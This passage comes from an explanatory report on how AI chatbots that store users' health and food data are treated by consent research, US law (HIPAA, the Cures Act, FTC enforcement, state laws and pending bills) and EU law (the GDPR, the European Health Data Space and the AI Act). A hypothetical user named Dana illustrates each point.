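Each option combined a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings can't show which of the two bothered people. They do show that agreeing to share data with an assistant is different from agreeing to share it with an advertiser. Participants also objected when the software kept a conclusion after the task it came from had ended. One person had brainstormed for a class called "acting for business", and the software recorded an interest in acting.

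The participants were unusually familiar with AI, so people who rarely use chatbots might be more alarmed. The participants were also judging conclusions that the researchers' software drew, rather than anything ChatGPT was known to have stored.

People who are ill may want an assistant to remember more. For *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients in China to keep diaries for four weeks about using language models and seeing doctors. One patient with a knee problem complained on the third day that the model couldn't remember her question from the day before. She later said that with a model she could be "completely unreserved", while some doctors were impatient.

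Of the 587 entries patients submitted, 478 described consulting only language models. The researchers paid for each valid entry but not for days without a consultation, which may have encouraged people to ask more questions. The patients were also young, with an average age of 25. The study is better evidence of why patients want continuity than of how often they would use a chatbot unpaid. Cao and colleagues also saw misplaced trust in how models handle private information, particularly among people who knew less about AI, but they give no figures for it.

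Someone who is ill may have a good reason to agree to long-term storage of their data and be glad they did. They may feel differently after recovering, which is a reason to ask for their consent again.

### People who never signed up

When ChatGPT invites Dana to add her family history, she enters her father's heart disease. He hasn't agreed to share this, and she can't consent for him. Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* argues that consent rules often assume data concern one person, while medical records and health conversations regularly contain facts about others.

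Genetic data are the clearest case because relatives share genes. If Dana uploads a test showing that she carries one copy of a variant linked to a disease, each of her children has a 50% chance of having inherited it. They can't withdraw that information, and they may not want to know it.

Food records also involve other people, though less obviously. A photograph of supper may show a guest's plate, and a household's sudden switch to gluten-free food may reveal that someone there has coeliac disease. Doctors' notes can contain the names and identifying numbers of the clinicians who wrote them. Dana's dietitian may have written frankly for colleagues without expecting a technology company to process the note.

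Shared accounts cause a more direct problem. One person Kaleva and colleagues interviewed shared an account with a partner, and the chatbot revealed the partner's health information. The participant found this funny, but a partner who wanted to keep a pregnancy or an infection private might object. Another participant gave the chatbot her own location while looking for abortion clinics for a friend who feared she was pregnant, so the friend's situation became part of the participant's chat history.

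Asking every relative, guest and clinician for permission would be unworkable, and doctors don't do it either. Dana's doctor records her father's heart disease without asking him first. People accept this because the doctor uses the information to treat Dana and has a duty to keep it confidential. An assistant could meet a similar standard if the company used facts about other people only to answer the user and stored as little as possible. "Heart disease in a close relative" would often be enough, without the father's name or details of his operation.

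### Children and teenagers

In July, OpenAI released its health feature only to adults, but an age limit on connecting records doesn't stop a 15-year-old from asking about dieting in an ordinary chat. A parent who asks for lunch ideas for a child with diabetes puts the child's diagnosis into a profile that the child may never see.

King and colleagues reviewed policies from May 2025 and found that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all allowed teenagers to have accounts. Google said it would train on teenagers' data only if they opted in, and Microsoft said it did not train on data from signed-in users under 18. OpenAI and Meta stated no separate rule for teenagers, so the researchers thought both companies probably trained on teenagers' chats by default. Anthropic barred anyone under 18 but did not require people to verify their age when they created an account, so the limit mainly excluded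 children who gave their real age.

Stricter checks and parental permission also have drawbacks. Liu and Liu warn that routinely informing parents could discourage teenagers from seeking help, especially when there is conflict at home. The 17-year-old recovering from anorexia in the weight-loss example might not ask anything if her parents had to approve the conversation. Liu and Liu would separate permission to process data from immediate help in a crisis, which should not have to wait for a parent. This would let her get urgent support, but it wouldn't settle whether the company may keep what she wrote.

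### How much weight consent can bear

The first reason to rely on consent is that these records are about Dana. American rules make it easier for patients to obtain their records and move them where they like, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes patients as the arbiters of their own data. Using the records can also help patients. Of the chatbot health users surveyed by Kikuchi and colleagues, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% called it somewhat helpful. These answers don't show that the advice was correct, but they do show that most of these users valued it.

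People also differ in which uses of their data they mind. Monteiro and colleagues found that participants were generally least comfortable sharing conclusions about their relationships, but views within each category varied so much that banning whole categories would block uses some participants welcomed. A regulator who decided for everyone would therefore get many individual cases wrong.

People arguably can't give meaningful consent because companies write the terms, choose the defaults and can change both, while each user has to work out the consequences alone. Giving users more information won't fix this if it comes as another long document. A user's consent also can't protect other people whose information appears in the profile, such as a father, a dinner guest or a child.

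These arguments apply more strongly to some decisions than to others. Dana can sensibly decide whether an assistant should read her blood test to explain it, because she knows what she is asking for and can judge whether the answer helped. Her agreement is a much weaker basis for using her data in training or advertising, or for transferring it to a new owner. Those uses have little to do with her question, are hard for her to picture and, in the case of training, are almost impossible to undo.

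### Better ways to ask

Researchers have proposed asking for consent by type of data, at the moment of use, and again after a set period. Liu and Liu propose a four-level design that combines all three, but it has not been tested on users.

| Kind of conversation | How the company would ask | How long it would keep the data |
|---|---|---|
| General health questions | Through the ordinary terms at sign-up | For a limited period that the user can adjust |
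| Mental health, short of a crisis | With a brief extra request; the chat continues if the user declines | Not routinely, if the user declines |
| A crisis | Not before offering help | Only as long as a safety review or the law requires |
| A long-term record of someone's life | With explicit permission, renewed periodically | Until the permission lapses |

**Consent by type of data** would suit food records in one important way, because it accounts for how many harmless entries can add up to a revealing profile. A question about supper would fall on the first level, but a year of such questions could pass a threshold that moves them to the last. However, the design has no obvious place for Dana's religious fasts, which are sensitive but aren't about mental health.

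Software also has to read a message to tell which level applies, so some processing always happens before consent. Liu and Liu would allow this first reading only to sort messages by level. They think the approach suits products built specifically for health, but warn that a general chatbot might have to scan every conversation for health content. ChatGPT is one of the hardest products to fit into this design because it now uses connected health data across ordinary conversations.

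ChatGPT's permission prompt asks for **consent at the moment of use**. Some participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted to approve each action that another company's tool took for them. The researchers warn that constant requests could become too burdensome, and tired users may just press "always allow". A better version would ask less often about routine facts and more often about unusual ones. Dana could give standing permission to check her allergies whenever she asks about food, but the assistant would still ask before using her mental health notes or sending anything to another company.

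Under Liu and Liu's proposal for **renewable consent**, the company would delete a user's long-term record unless the user renewed permission. This would help people whose needs change, such as a patient who wanted an assistant to remember everything during an illness. Deletion by default works well for old sleep readings but is risky for a nut allergy, because a user who ignored the renewal reminder might later get a recipe with walnuts. The assistant could keep a short safety list separately, or ask about allergies again before suggesting food.

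Liu and Liu want designers to test these consent requests with people who have disabilities, limited health literacy or little experience with technology, and with people in emotional distress. The tests would measure whether users understood the choice, felt confident about it, found it burdensome or gave up. The share of people who click "agree" would be a poor measure of success, because a confusing screen with one large button could get many people to click without understanding the choice.

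## What does US law protect once health data reach a chatbot?

Dana's consent is a weak basis for training, advertising or a sale of her data, so it matters whether the law restricts these uses whatever she agreed to. In the United States, this depends mostly on who holds the data. HIPAA protects the blood test results her hospital holds but not the copy she sends to a chatbot company. For that copy, she has to rely on general consumer protection law, a federal rule about breaches and, in some states, a health privacy law that may also cover her food log.

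### Where HIPAA protection ends

HIPAA binds only certain organisations: most healthcare providers, health plans, the clearinghouses that process insurance claims, and contractors that handle patient data for any of them. The Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone* gives the example of a prescription list, which HIPAA protects in the pharmacy's files but not in the discount app where the patient found a coupon.

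An organisation covered by HIPAA may use Dana's information to treat her, get paid and run its business. It needs her written permission to sell the information or use it for most marketing, and it must tell her about a breach. She can't sue under HIPAA herself. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the law, and state attorneys general can also sue over violations.

HHS's *FAQs* (2019) explain that if HIPAA doesn't bind an app's maker, either directly or as a contractor, it stops protecting the records a patient sends to the app once the app receives them. Dana's latest HbA1c result would lose HIPAA protection in this way if it were sent to such an app.

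| Where the result is | Does HIPAA apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and hospital records | Yes | Both organisations are healthcare providers |
| Patient portal | Yes | The hospital runs it, or pays a contractor to run it |
| An intermediary that fetches the result | Only if it works for the hospital or another covered organisation | An intermediary that acts for Dana is outside the law |
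| The chatbot company's synced copy | No | The company received it at Dana's request |
| The conversation, and any memory saved from it | No | The same company holds them |
| A printout that Dana gives her dietitian | Yes, for the dietitian's copy | The dietitian is usually a covered provider |

Geoghegan, the privacy lawyer, told The Record that connecting records to ChatGPT would remove HIPAA's protection from them. This is true of the copy ChatGPT receives, but HIPAA still protects the hospital's original, so the same blood test can be under two sets of rules. HIPAA never covered a food log that Dana keeps for herself.

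According to the law firm Barclay Damon, HIPAA does apply to an app if a hospital hires a developer to build it and offers it to patients, and the hospital can be liable for what the app discloses. The same language model could therefore be covered when Dana opens it through her hospital but not when she opens it on her own account. Amazon is a partial exception among the companies that launched assistants in 2026, because HIPAA covers the patient information that its One Medical clinics and pharmacy hold.

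### How the Cures Act made the transfer easy

Patients have long had a right to their records under HIPAA, but a hospital could take weeks to send them, often on paper. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 banned "information blocking", meaning practices likely to interfere with lawful access to electronic health information. It also led to rules, which HHS finalised in March 2020, requiring record systems to offer a standard application programming interface (API) through which an app can request a patient's data in a common format. Dana can now sign in to her portal once and let an assistant fetch each new result.

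Under the 2019 guidance, a hospital must generally send records to the patient's chosen app, even if the hospital doubts the app's security, according to a summary by JD Supra, a legal news site. The hospital is not liable under HIPAA for what the app does afterwards. Patients and others had filed more than 1,600 complaints about information blocking with HHS by February 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

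Easy access lets patients check their records for errors, have them corrected and share them for research, as the trade publication HIPAA Journal notes. But EPIC's *New Rule Promotes Patient Access But Raises Privacy Concern* (2020) quotes the head of the American Medical Association, who warned that the practices "jeopardize patient privacy" and could make patients less willing to use health technology. The rules did leave a gap in protection, because they made records easier to move without extending HIPAA to the apps that receive them.

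### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices by most businesses. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them, such as whether a company shares their health data. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Neither test depends on the type of data, so both can cover practices involving food logs or inferred pregnancies as well as medical records.

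In practice, this law is strongest when a company breaks a promise, but it also limits how a company can change one. In a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the FTC treated it as unfair to apply a looser privacy policy to data that customers had provided under a stricter one. OpenAI could therefore face legal trouble if it quietly began using Dana's existing records for advertising, but it has more freedom to set new terms for data it collects later.

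Dana can't sue under this law, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence. The FTC can seek fines when a company breaks a specific rule, which is one reason the Health Breach Notification Rule matters.

That rule covers "personal health records" outside HIPAA, meaning electronic records that can draw health information from several sources and are managed mainly for the individual. The FTC updated the rule in 2024 to clarify that it covers health apps, including services that track diet. A food-logging app that can also import readings from a watch probably falls within it. ChatGPT's health feature, which combines hospital records with Apple Health, fits the definition closely. It is less clear whether the rule covers an ordinary chatbot with no connected data. The FTC also said that the rule can cover health information that a company infers from other data, such as purchases.

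After a breach, the company must tell the people affected within 60 days and notify the FTC. If the breach affects at least 500 people in one state, it must also tell the news media. Unauthorised sharing by the company itself counts as a breach. Fines can exceed $50,000 per violation, but the rule doesn't limit what data a company collects or stop it from using the data internally.

### What past cases have reached

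The FTC's best-known cases against health apps all began with data that reached advertising or analytics companies.

| App | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Flo, a period tracker | It sent Facebook, Google and others details of users' periods and pregnancies after promising to keep them private | Settlement in January 2021 with no fine; Flo had to get consent before sharing health data and accept an outside review |
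| GoodRx, a prescription discount service | It shared users' medicines and health conditions with Facebook and Google despite its promises | $1.5 million penalty in February 2023, the first under the breach rule; a ban on sharing health data for advertising |
| BetterHelp, an online therapy service | It gave Facebook, Snapchat and others data that revealed who had sought therapy | Settlement in March 2023 with $7.8 million for customers; a similar advertising ban |
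| Premom, an ovulation tracker | It shared health data with Google and a marketing company without users' permission | $100,000 penalty in May 2023 under the breach rule, and another $100,000 to two states and Washington, D.C.; a similar advertising ban |

The penalties were small for the larger companies. GoodRx paid about 0.2% of its previous year's revenue. The bans on sharing data for advertising probably mattered more, because they restrict a profitable use for years, and violating an FTC order can bring much larger fines.

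In the BetterHelp case, the FTC also alleged that the company had displayed a seal implying that it complied with HIPAA, although no government agency had reviewed its practices. A similar claim by a chatbot company could be deceptive too.

The four cases offer Dana some protection if an assistant secretly sends her list of medicines to Meta. They offer little guidance on a company that uses the list for its own purposes and mentions this somewhere in a long policy. None of them involved a company that trained a model on its users' health conversations or inferred a diagnosis from their meals.

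Private lawsuits have sometimes cost companies more than the FTC's cases. Flo's users sued Flo, Google and Meta in California over the same kind of sharing. Google agreed to pay $48 million and Flo $8 million. Meta went to trial, and in August 2025 a jury found it liable under a 1967 state law against eavesdropping, which allows damages of $5,000 per violation. The law isn't specific to health, so it could also apply to chatbots whose websites contain tracking code.

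### The FTC's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is investigating two of the companies that offer health assistants, Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported that the agency had subpoenaed them, and a spokesperson confirmed this in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency said it was gathering information about potential consumer protection violations, in an inquiry it had started in the summer.

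Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), drawing on Curi's source, reports that the FTC sent the demands on 14 October and that each ran to more than 50 pages. They covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and documents about privacy policies. The FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and to make executives testify. Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would "engage constructively".

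Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

These reports concern AI safety incidents in general, and none mentions health records. The request for marketing and privacy documents is still relevant because the FTC needs them to compare a company's promises with its conduct, as it did with GoodRx. However, the demands are for gathering evidence, and many investigations end without a case.

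### State health privacy laws

Dana's other rights depend on her state. Three state laws show how much the protection varies.

| | Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) | California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (1981, since amended) | Virginia's SB 754 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Almost any business that serves people in Washington, whatever its size | Healthcare providers, health plans and their contractors; also businesses whose software is designed to maintain medical information | Businesses that sell or offer goods or services to consumers |
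| What it demands | Consent for collection or sharing beyond what the requested service needs; signed permission for a sale; access and deletion | Permission for most disclosures of medical information; careful storage and disposal | Consent before obtaining, disclosing or selling reproductive or sexual health information |
| Who can sue | The attorney general, and individuals who can show harm to their business or property | Patients, who can claim $1,000 for a negligent release without proving a loss, and public prosecutors | The attorney general, and individuals who have suffered a loss |
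| Food log | Probably, if it reveals something about health | Uncertain, unless it came from a healthcare provider | Only if it reveals reproductive or sexual health |
| Inference | Yes, if it identifies a person's health status | Uncertain | Yes, if it concerns reproductive or sexual health |

Washington's act fits health assistants best because its definition of health data explicitly covers health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning. Under the state attorney general's guidance, a toilet paper purchase is not normally health data, but information collected by an app that tracks digestion is. A shop's prediction that a customer is pregnant is also protected under the guidance, even if it is based only on her purchases. By the same reasoning, the act probably does not cover a receipt for Dana's lentils, but it does cover an assistant's note that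 she seems to have diabetes.

The act could also restrict training. An assistant needs Dana's HbA1c result to explain it to her, so the company doesn't need separate consent for that use. Training a future model is much harder to describe as part of the service she requested. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that rules of this kind, if courts read them narrowly, could stop companies from training on shared health data regardless of their own policies. But few cases have tested the act. The first private lawsuit under it, against Amazon in February 2025, concerned location data. Private plaintiffs must also show harm to business or property, which is a serious obstacle for someone whose only injury is that strangers know her diagnosis.

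California's law is older and centres on medical care. It treats some app makers as healthcare providers, including those whose software lets people manage their medical information. ChatGPT's health page may fit that description because it stores records for the user, but a general chatbot that only receives a question about metformin probably doesn't. Dana's hospital result is the most likely to be protected, because the law defines medical information partly by whether it comes from a provider.

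Virginia's law is narrow, but an assistant can easily fall under it by accident. A food diary that suddenly lacks wine and raw fish isn't itself reproductive health information, but the law probably applies if the assistant infers a pregnancy from the diary and the company discloses that inference without consent.

### New York's vetoed act

New York's legislature passed a broader bill, the New York Health Information Privacy Act, in January 2025, but Governor Hochul vetoed it. It would have extended protections like HIPAA's to apps and fitness trackers and banned the sale of their health data. According to Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Vetoes Bill With Health-Data Privacy Restrictions* (2025), businesses would also have had to wait at least 24 hours before asking a consumer for consent to collect health information. That delay would have prevented companies from placing the request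 in the middle of a sign-up process that the user was eager to finish.

Only the attorney general could have enforced the act. Morrison Foerster's *New York's NYHIPA Faces Veto Calls* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 per violation or 20% of the company's yearly revenue from New York consumers, whichever is greater. For a large company, that would have been far more than any amount in the FTC's cases.

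Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the act on 19 December 2025. In her memo, she called it "well-intentioned" but said that its broad definitions would make it unclear what it regulated (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *New York governor vetoes health information privacy act*). The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) argued that the act would have raised costs and disrupted services that have little to do with healthcare. Heather Mulligan of the Business Council, one of more than 50 organisations that had called for a veto, warned of higher costs and less choice for consumers (Mulligan, 2025, *Reject N.Y. Health Information Privacy Act*).

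The act's sponsors accused Hochul of putting "the interests of Big Tech" first. They argued in their *Statement From Senator Liz Krueger And Assemblymember Linda Rosenthal On Governor's Veto* (2025) that most people wrongly believe HIPAA protects all their health data, while companies collect, track and sell it.

The objection about breadth is stronger for some parts of the act than for others. Washington's law, in force since 2024, already defines health data very broadly. But Ballard Spahr's *New York Governor Vetoes NY Health Privacy Act* notes that New York's version would also have reached employee data, financial institutions and data that companies had already de-identified under HIPAA's standards. It would also have covered visitors to the state, whom a company would struggle to identify without tracking location. A narrower act could drop these provisions and still cover Dana's chats.

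### Bills in Congress

The Health Information Privacy Reform Act is the federal bill that would change the most for Dana. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a doctor, introduced it in November 2025 to cover health data outside HIPAA. Cassidy argued that Americans have "few legal protections and control" over health information from their devices, according to Roll Call's *CDC, public health preparedness nominees advance in Senate* (2026). The Senate health committee approved a rewritten version 22 to 0 on 30 July 2026.

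Under the bill, Dana could see the health data a company holds about her, correct it, move it elsewhere and require the company to delete it within 30 days. Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026) describes the main additions in the rewritten version:

- Companies could collect, use and keep only the health information they reasonably need, with exceptions for purposes such as research and fraud prevention.
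- They would need written permission to sell, license or transfer it, or to use it for marketing.
- HHS would have to write binding rules on how much health data companies may use to train and run AI models, and review them at least every three years.
- Removing a standard list of identifiers would no longer be enough to make data anonymous. A company would need at least an expert's judgement that the risk of re-identification was very small.

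The last change would matter for food diaries, which can identify someone even without a name. The transfer rule might also have made it harder for Character.AI to pass users' chats to a buyer without asking them, although the detailed rules could make exceptions for company sales. The bill would stop companies from giving health data to government agencies without a warrant, subpoena or similar order, but courts could still demand it.

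The rewritten version also dropped a useful safeguard. The U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, as Cassidy introduced it, would have required a company to warn patients in plain language, before fetching their records, that HIPAA would no longer protect those records. Dana would have seen that warning as she signed in to her hospital's portal. The warning would be less necessary if the new rules were as strong as HIPAA's, but nobody has written them yet.

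This is the Petrie-Flom Center's main concern. HHS and the FTC would have 18 months to write the rules, and companies could then challenge them in court. A federal judge struck down HHS's last attempt to extend health privacy, a 2024 rule on reproductive health records, about a year after the department issued it. The Center expects cautious agencies to copy HIPAA, which would give a fertility log and a step count the same default protection. The bill also gives individuals no right to sue. No committee member spoke against the bill, but Alston & Bird expects resistance from digital health companies, app developers and advertising platforms.

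Two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Mary Gay Scanlon, introduced a narrower bill in the summer, the Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026. It would stop data brokers from selling health and location data. 9to5Mac relays a report that the new version would cover data people enter into AI systems and stop other companies from selling it to brokers. In *Warren, Scanlon to Renew Fight To Block Greedy Data Brokers*, Warren's office justifies the ban by pointing to brokers who sold the locations of people visiting abortion clinics. Unlike Cassidy's bill, this one mainly covers sales, so it would do less to limit how a company uses Dana's profile itself.

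The SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill in the House, would create a single national privacy standard for consumer data in general. According to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026), 22 states have now passed their own privacy laws, and supporters of the bill told a hearing in June that small businesses struggle with the differences between them. Critics replied that the bill would weaken stronger state protections and favour large technology companies. If it overrode Washington's act, people there could lose one of the few American laws that clearly cover health inferences. Cassidy's bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

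All three bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. IFEBP's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* records no step for Cassidy's bill after it was placed on the Senate's calendar on 4 August. Cassidy is also leaving the Senate, and Votewiser's *Bill Cassidy LA Republican Senator* reproduces his election-night post congratulating Louisiana's senator-elect. Someone else would therefore have to reintroduce the bill, perhaps its Democratic cosponsor, Senator Maggie Hassan.

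## How do European and other data protection laws treat these profiles?

If Dana lived in Germany, the law would protect her blood test result whether her hospital or a chatbot company held it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, including American companies that offer services to Europeans. Christakis calls this a fundamental difference from the American system, because the GDPR also applies to companies outside the healthcare system.

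### A ban with exceptions

Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing special-category data unless one of ten exceptions applies. This data includes information about a person's health, religious or philosophical beliefs, ethnic origin, political opinions and sex life. Processing means practically anything a company can do with data, such as collecting, storing or analysing it.

Two of the exceptions might suit a health assistant. One allows processing that is necessary for healthcare, but it depends on a professional with a duty of secrecy, and a chatbot normally answers without such a professional. The other is the user's explicit consent. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2024), requires the company to present its purposes for using the data accurately, completely and in a way people can easily understand. Few users may understand these purposes in practice,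 but a company that never asks for explicit consent will struggle to find another exception that applies.

The ban also covers what Dana types about her father's heart disease, because the CJEU has held that it applies to information about other people as well as the user. No exception clearly fits a passing mention of a relative.

The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Dana could also complain to a regulator or sue for compensation.

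### Applying the other rules to an assistant that gathers everything

Consent lifts the ban, but the company still has to follow the GDPR's general principles.

Under **purpose limitation**, a company must collect data for specific, stated purposes and not reuse the data in ways incompatible with them. "Improving our services" is a much less specific purpose than explaining a blood test. Christakis found that the boundary between answering users and using their data for other purposes was poorly defined in the five products launched in early 2026.

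Data minimisation is a legal duty in the EU, and the CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) shows how closely judges may examine compliance. Lithuania had required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and it published the declarations online, including the names of their partners. The court thought a general reference to a spouse or partner would have been enough for preventing corruption. The same reasoning would favour leaving the father's name out of Dana's family history.

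**Storage limitation** requires a company to delete or anonymize data it no longer needs. Christakis found that only Perplexity had published even part of its retention periods for health data.

The **right of access** lets people get a copy of the data a company holds about them. The 80 ChatGPT users in Dash and colleagues' study used it to get their files. GPT-4o labelled 7% of the saved memories as special-category data, and 54% of participants (probably counting only those with memories) had at least one such entry. Almost two-thirds of the 80 lived in Europe. The study suggests that sensitive profiles can build up in Europe without any special health product, but it doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law, because it didn't examine what these users had consented to.

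The right also extends to a company's conclusions about someone. In a 2017 case about an Irish accountancy exam, the court held that an examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data. A note that Dana seems to have diabetes would presumably be her personal data too. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's export files no longer seem to include memories, but a European user could still formally request those memories.

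The narrower right to **portability** lets people move data they gave one service to another. Dana could take her food log with her, but the company wouldn't have to hand over its inferences in reusable form.

### Whether food counts as health or religious data

The GDPR has no special rule for food, so the answer depends on how courts treat data that reveal something sensitive indirectly.

The CJEU's *Opinion 1/15* (2017) found that the EU could not conclude a draft agreement to send airline booking records to Canada as it was written. Such records can include requests for special meals. The CJEU observed that the records could reveal passengers' "dietary habits or their state of health" and might even provide sensitive information. This wording suggests that dietary habits are private but not always sensitive. But the opinion rested on the EU's charter of fundamental rights and did not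 interpret Article 9.

The Lithuanian case dealt with data of that kind, since a partner's name isn't sensitive in itself but can disclose someone's sexual orientation. The GDPR's wording left room for doubt because it refers to data "revealing" religious beliefs but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" might imply a closer link between the data and the sensitive fact. The CJEU rejected that distinction and held that the stricter rules also cover data from which someone could work out a sensitive fact by comparison or deduction.

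Two years later, the court applied this to online medicine orders. A German pharmacist sold medicines on Amazon, and a rival sued because customers had not explicitly consented to the use of their health data. The medicines needed no prescription, so a customer might have been buying them for someone else. The CJEU still held that the orders were health data, because they linked an identifiable person to a medicine and its uses. It was enough that the customer was probably the user, and it did not matter whether a conclusion about the customer's health was correct or whether the pharmacist wanted to draw one. Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* discusses the ruling, which went further than the court's adviser, the Advocate General, had recommended.

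No ruling has applied these tests to a food diary. The table gives the most likely results.

| Entry in a dietary profile | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nut allergy | Health data | It states a medical condition, so no deduction is needed |
| Standing preference for halal food | Data revealing religious belief | The user is probably Muslim, and certainty isn't required |
| One meal of lentils, 600 calories | Ordinary personal data | It supports no conclusion about health or religion |
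| A year's calorie log | Probably health data | It can reveal changes in appetite, restriction or treatment for diabetes |
| "User seems to have diabetes" | Health data | It is a conclusion about health, even if it is wrong |

The calorie log is the hardest case because a meal, unlike a medicine, usually has no known medical use. Berke and colleagues' models were only slightly better than chance at inferring diabetes from most customers' shopping, and the court hasn't said how reliable a deduction must be. In 2015 the EU's data protection authorities advised that lifestyle data become health data when a company uses them to draw conclusions about someone's health. A log that an assistant uses to help Dana manage her blood sugar would easily meet that test.

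In a 2023 case against Meta, the court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the ban applies to the whole set. A company that stores Dana's calorie log with her diagnosis would be wise to treat her entire dietary profile as special-category data.

The problem with this broad reading is that a supermarket might need explicit consent to keep a receipt if any possible deduction is enough. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch doubted that the Lithuanian ruling applied generally, arguing that context and intended use matter. The pharmacy ruling weakens that argument about intended use, although medicine orders are much more closely related to health than groceries are.

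The pharmacy case also made the rules easier to enforce, because the CJEU ruled that national laws may let competitors sue over GDPR violations as unfair business practices. In Germany, the maker of a food-logging app that asks for proper consent could therefore sue to stop a rival that doesn't.

### Why the early products left Europe out

According to Christakis, Europe was excluded because the products connect to medical records, wearables and other apps. Systematic use of health data must satisfy Article 9 of the GDPR, software with a medical purpose may need approval as a medical device, and such systems would probably count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

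The exclusion appears to have continued. In June, OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* listed the waitlist as available in every country the company served except the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The general release in July covered only the United States, as does the preview of Copilot Health. Europeans can still type their symptoms into the ordinary versions of these chatbots.

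Christakis therefore thinks the companies handled the launches badly. Each product combined connections to health data with privacy protections, such as separate memory and no training on health conversations. Only the connections created new legal obstacles. The companies could first have offered the protections everywhere, for the health conversations people were already having, and added the connections later where the law allowed. Instead, he argues, people with the strongest data protection law couldn't use the chatbots' most private setting.

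A company could reply that the two parts are harder to separate than they seem. A space labelled "Health" encourages people to disclose more, and advertising it could make a general chatbot look like a medical product. Early users held most of their health conversations outside that space, and protecting such conversations would mean scanning ordinary chats to find them.

These are good reasons not to copy the American product exactly, but they don't justify giving a European who types in a diagnosis weaker protection against its use in training. The GDPR already applies to that message. A company could turn off training on all consumer chats by default, or offer a clearly marked private mode for any subject, without connecting any medical records.

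### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that sets up a system for moving health records, entered into force in March 2025. Most of its rules will take effect in stages from 2027 to 2031. Patients will be able to see their electronic records free of charge, download them in a common European format and restrict which professionals can access them. Patient summaries and prescriptions are due to be available across borders from March 2029, and laboratory results and scans from March 2031.

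The regulation mainly helps patients share records with healthcare providers. Unlike the American rules, it doesn't give every consumer app a standard way to connect to a hospital's system. If Dana lived in Germany, she could download her HbA1c result and upload it to a chatbot herself, and the GDPR would protect the chatbot's copy.

Wellness apps have their own rules. A food-logging app will probably count as one if its maker intends it to provide information about people's health. If the maker claims that the app works with electronic medical records, the app must carry a label showing that it meets common technical requirements. The label doesn't certify that the nutritional advice is correct or that the company avoids advertising. The app may send data to a patient's record only if the patient consents, and the patient can choose which kinds of data to send. Dana could therefore share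 her carbohydrate totals with her doctor but leave out her meal photographs.

The regulation also covers secondary use. Researchers, companies and public bodies will be able to apply to a national health data access body for a permit to use health data for approved purposes, including research and some kinds of AI development. They will have to work in a secure computing environment and will not be allowed to use the data for advertising or to make harmful decisions about individuals, such as raising their insurance premiums. People can opt out of secondary use.

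Christakis points out that the company behind a private assistant could avoid this process. A university that wanted to study diet and diabetes would need a permit, but a company with millions of connected profiles could draw similar conclusions from its own data with users' consent. The regulation can narrow this gap by requiring makers of wellness apps to share data with permit holders, but it doesn't require a company to get a permit for its own analysis.

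### When an assistant becomes a medical device

Whether EU medical device law applies to software depends largely on what the maker says it is for. Software intended to diagnose, monitor, predict or treat a disease is a medical device, but software for general lifestyle or well-being is not. The law would normally cover an app that tells Dana how to change her metformin dose, but not one that suggests recipes with more vegetables. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an independent assessment before it goes on sale.

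A general assistant can go from discussing recipes to discussing medicines in one conversation. Liu and Liu warn that developers may avoid this scrutiny by marketing a product as non-clinical even though it performs similar functions to a clinical one. A disclaimer on the sign-up page might support the maker's stated purpose, but advertising that promises to interpret symptoms would undermine it.

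The AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to risk, builds on the same classification. An assistant that needs independent assessment as a medical device will generally also be a high-risk AI system. Its maker must then manage risks, control the quality of the data used to develop it and allow for human oversight. The maker of a recipe assistant without a medical purpose has much lighter duties, mainly to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Separately, AI that insurers use to assess risk or set prices for individuals' life and health insurance is listed as high-risk, which could matter if a dietary profile reached an insurer.

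### What the EU has changed, and what it has only proposed

The EU has already postponed most of the high-risk duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, in June. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives the main dates:

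- The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI has applied since 2 August 2026.
- Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as insurance pricing, start on 2 December 2027.
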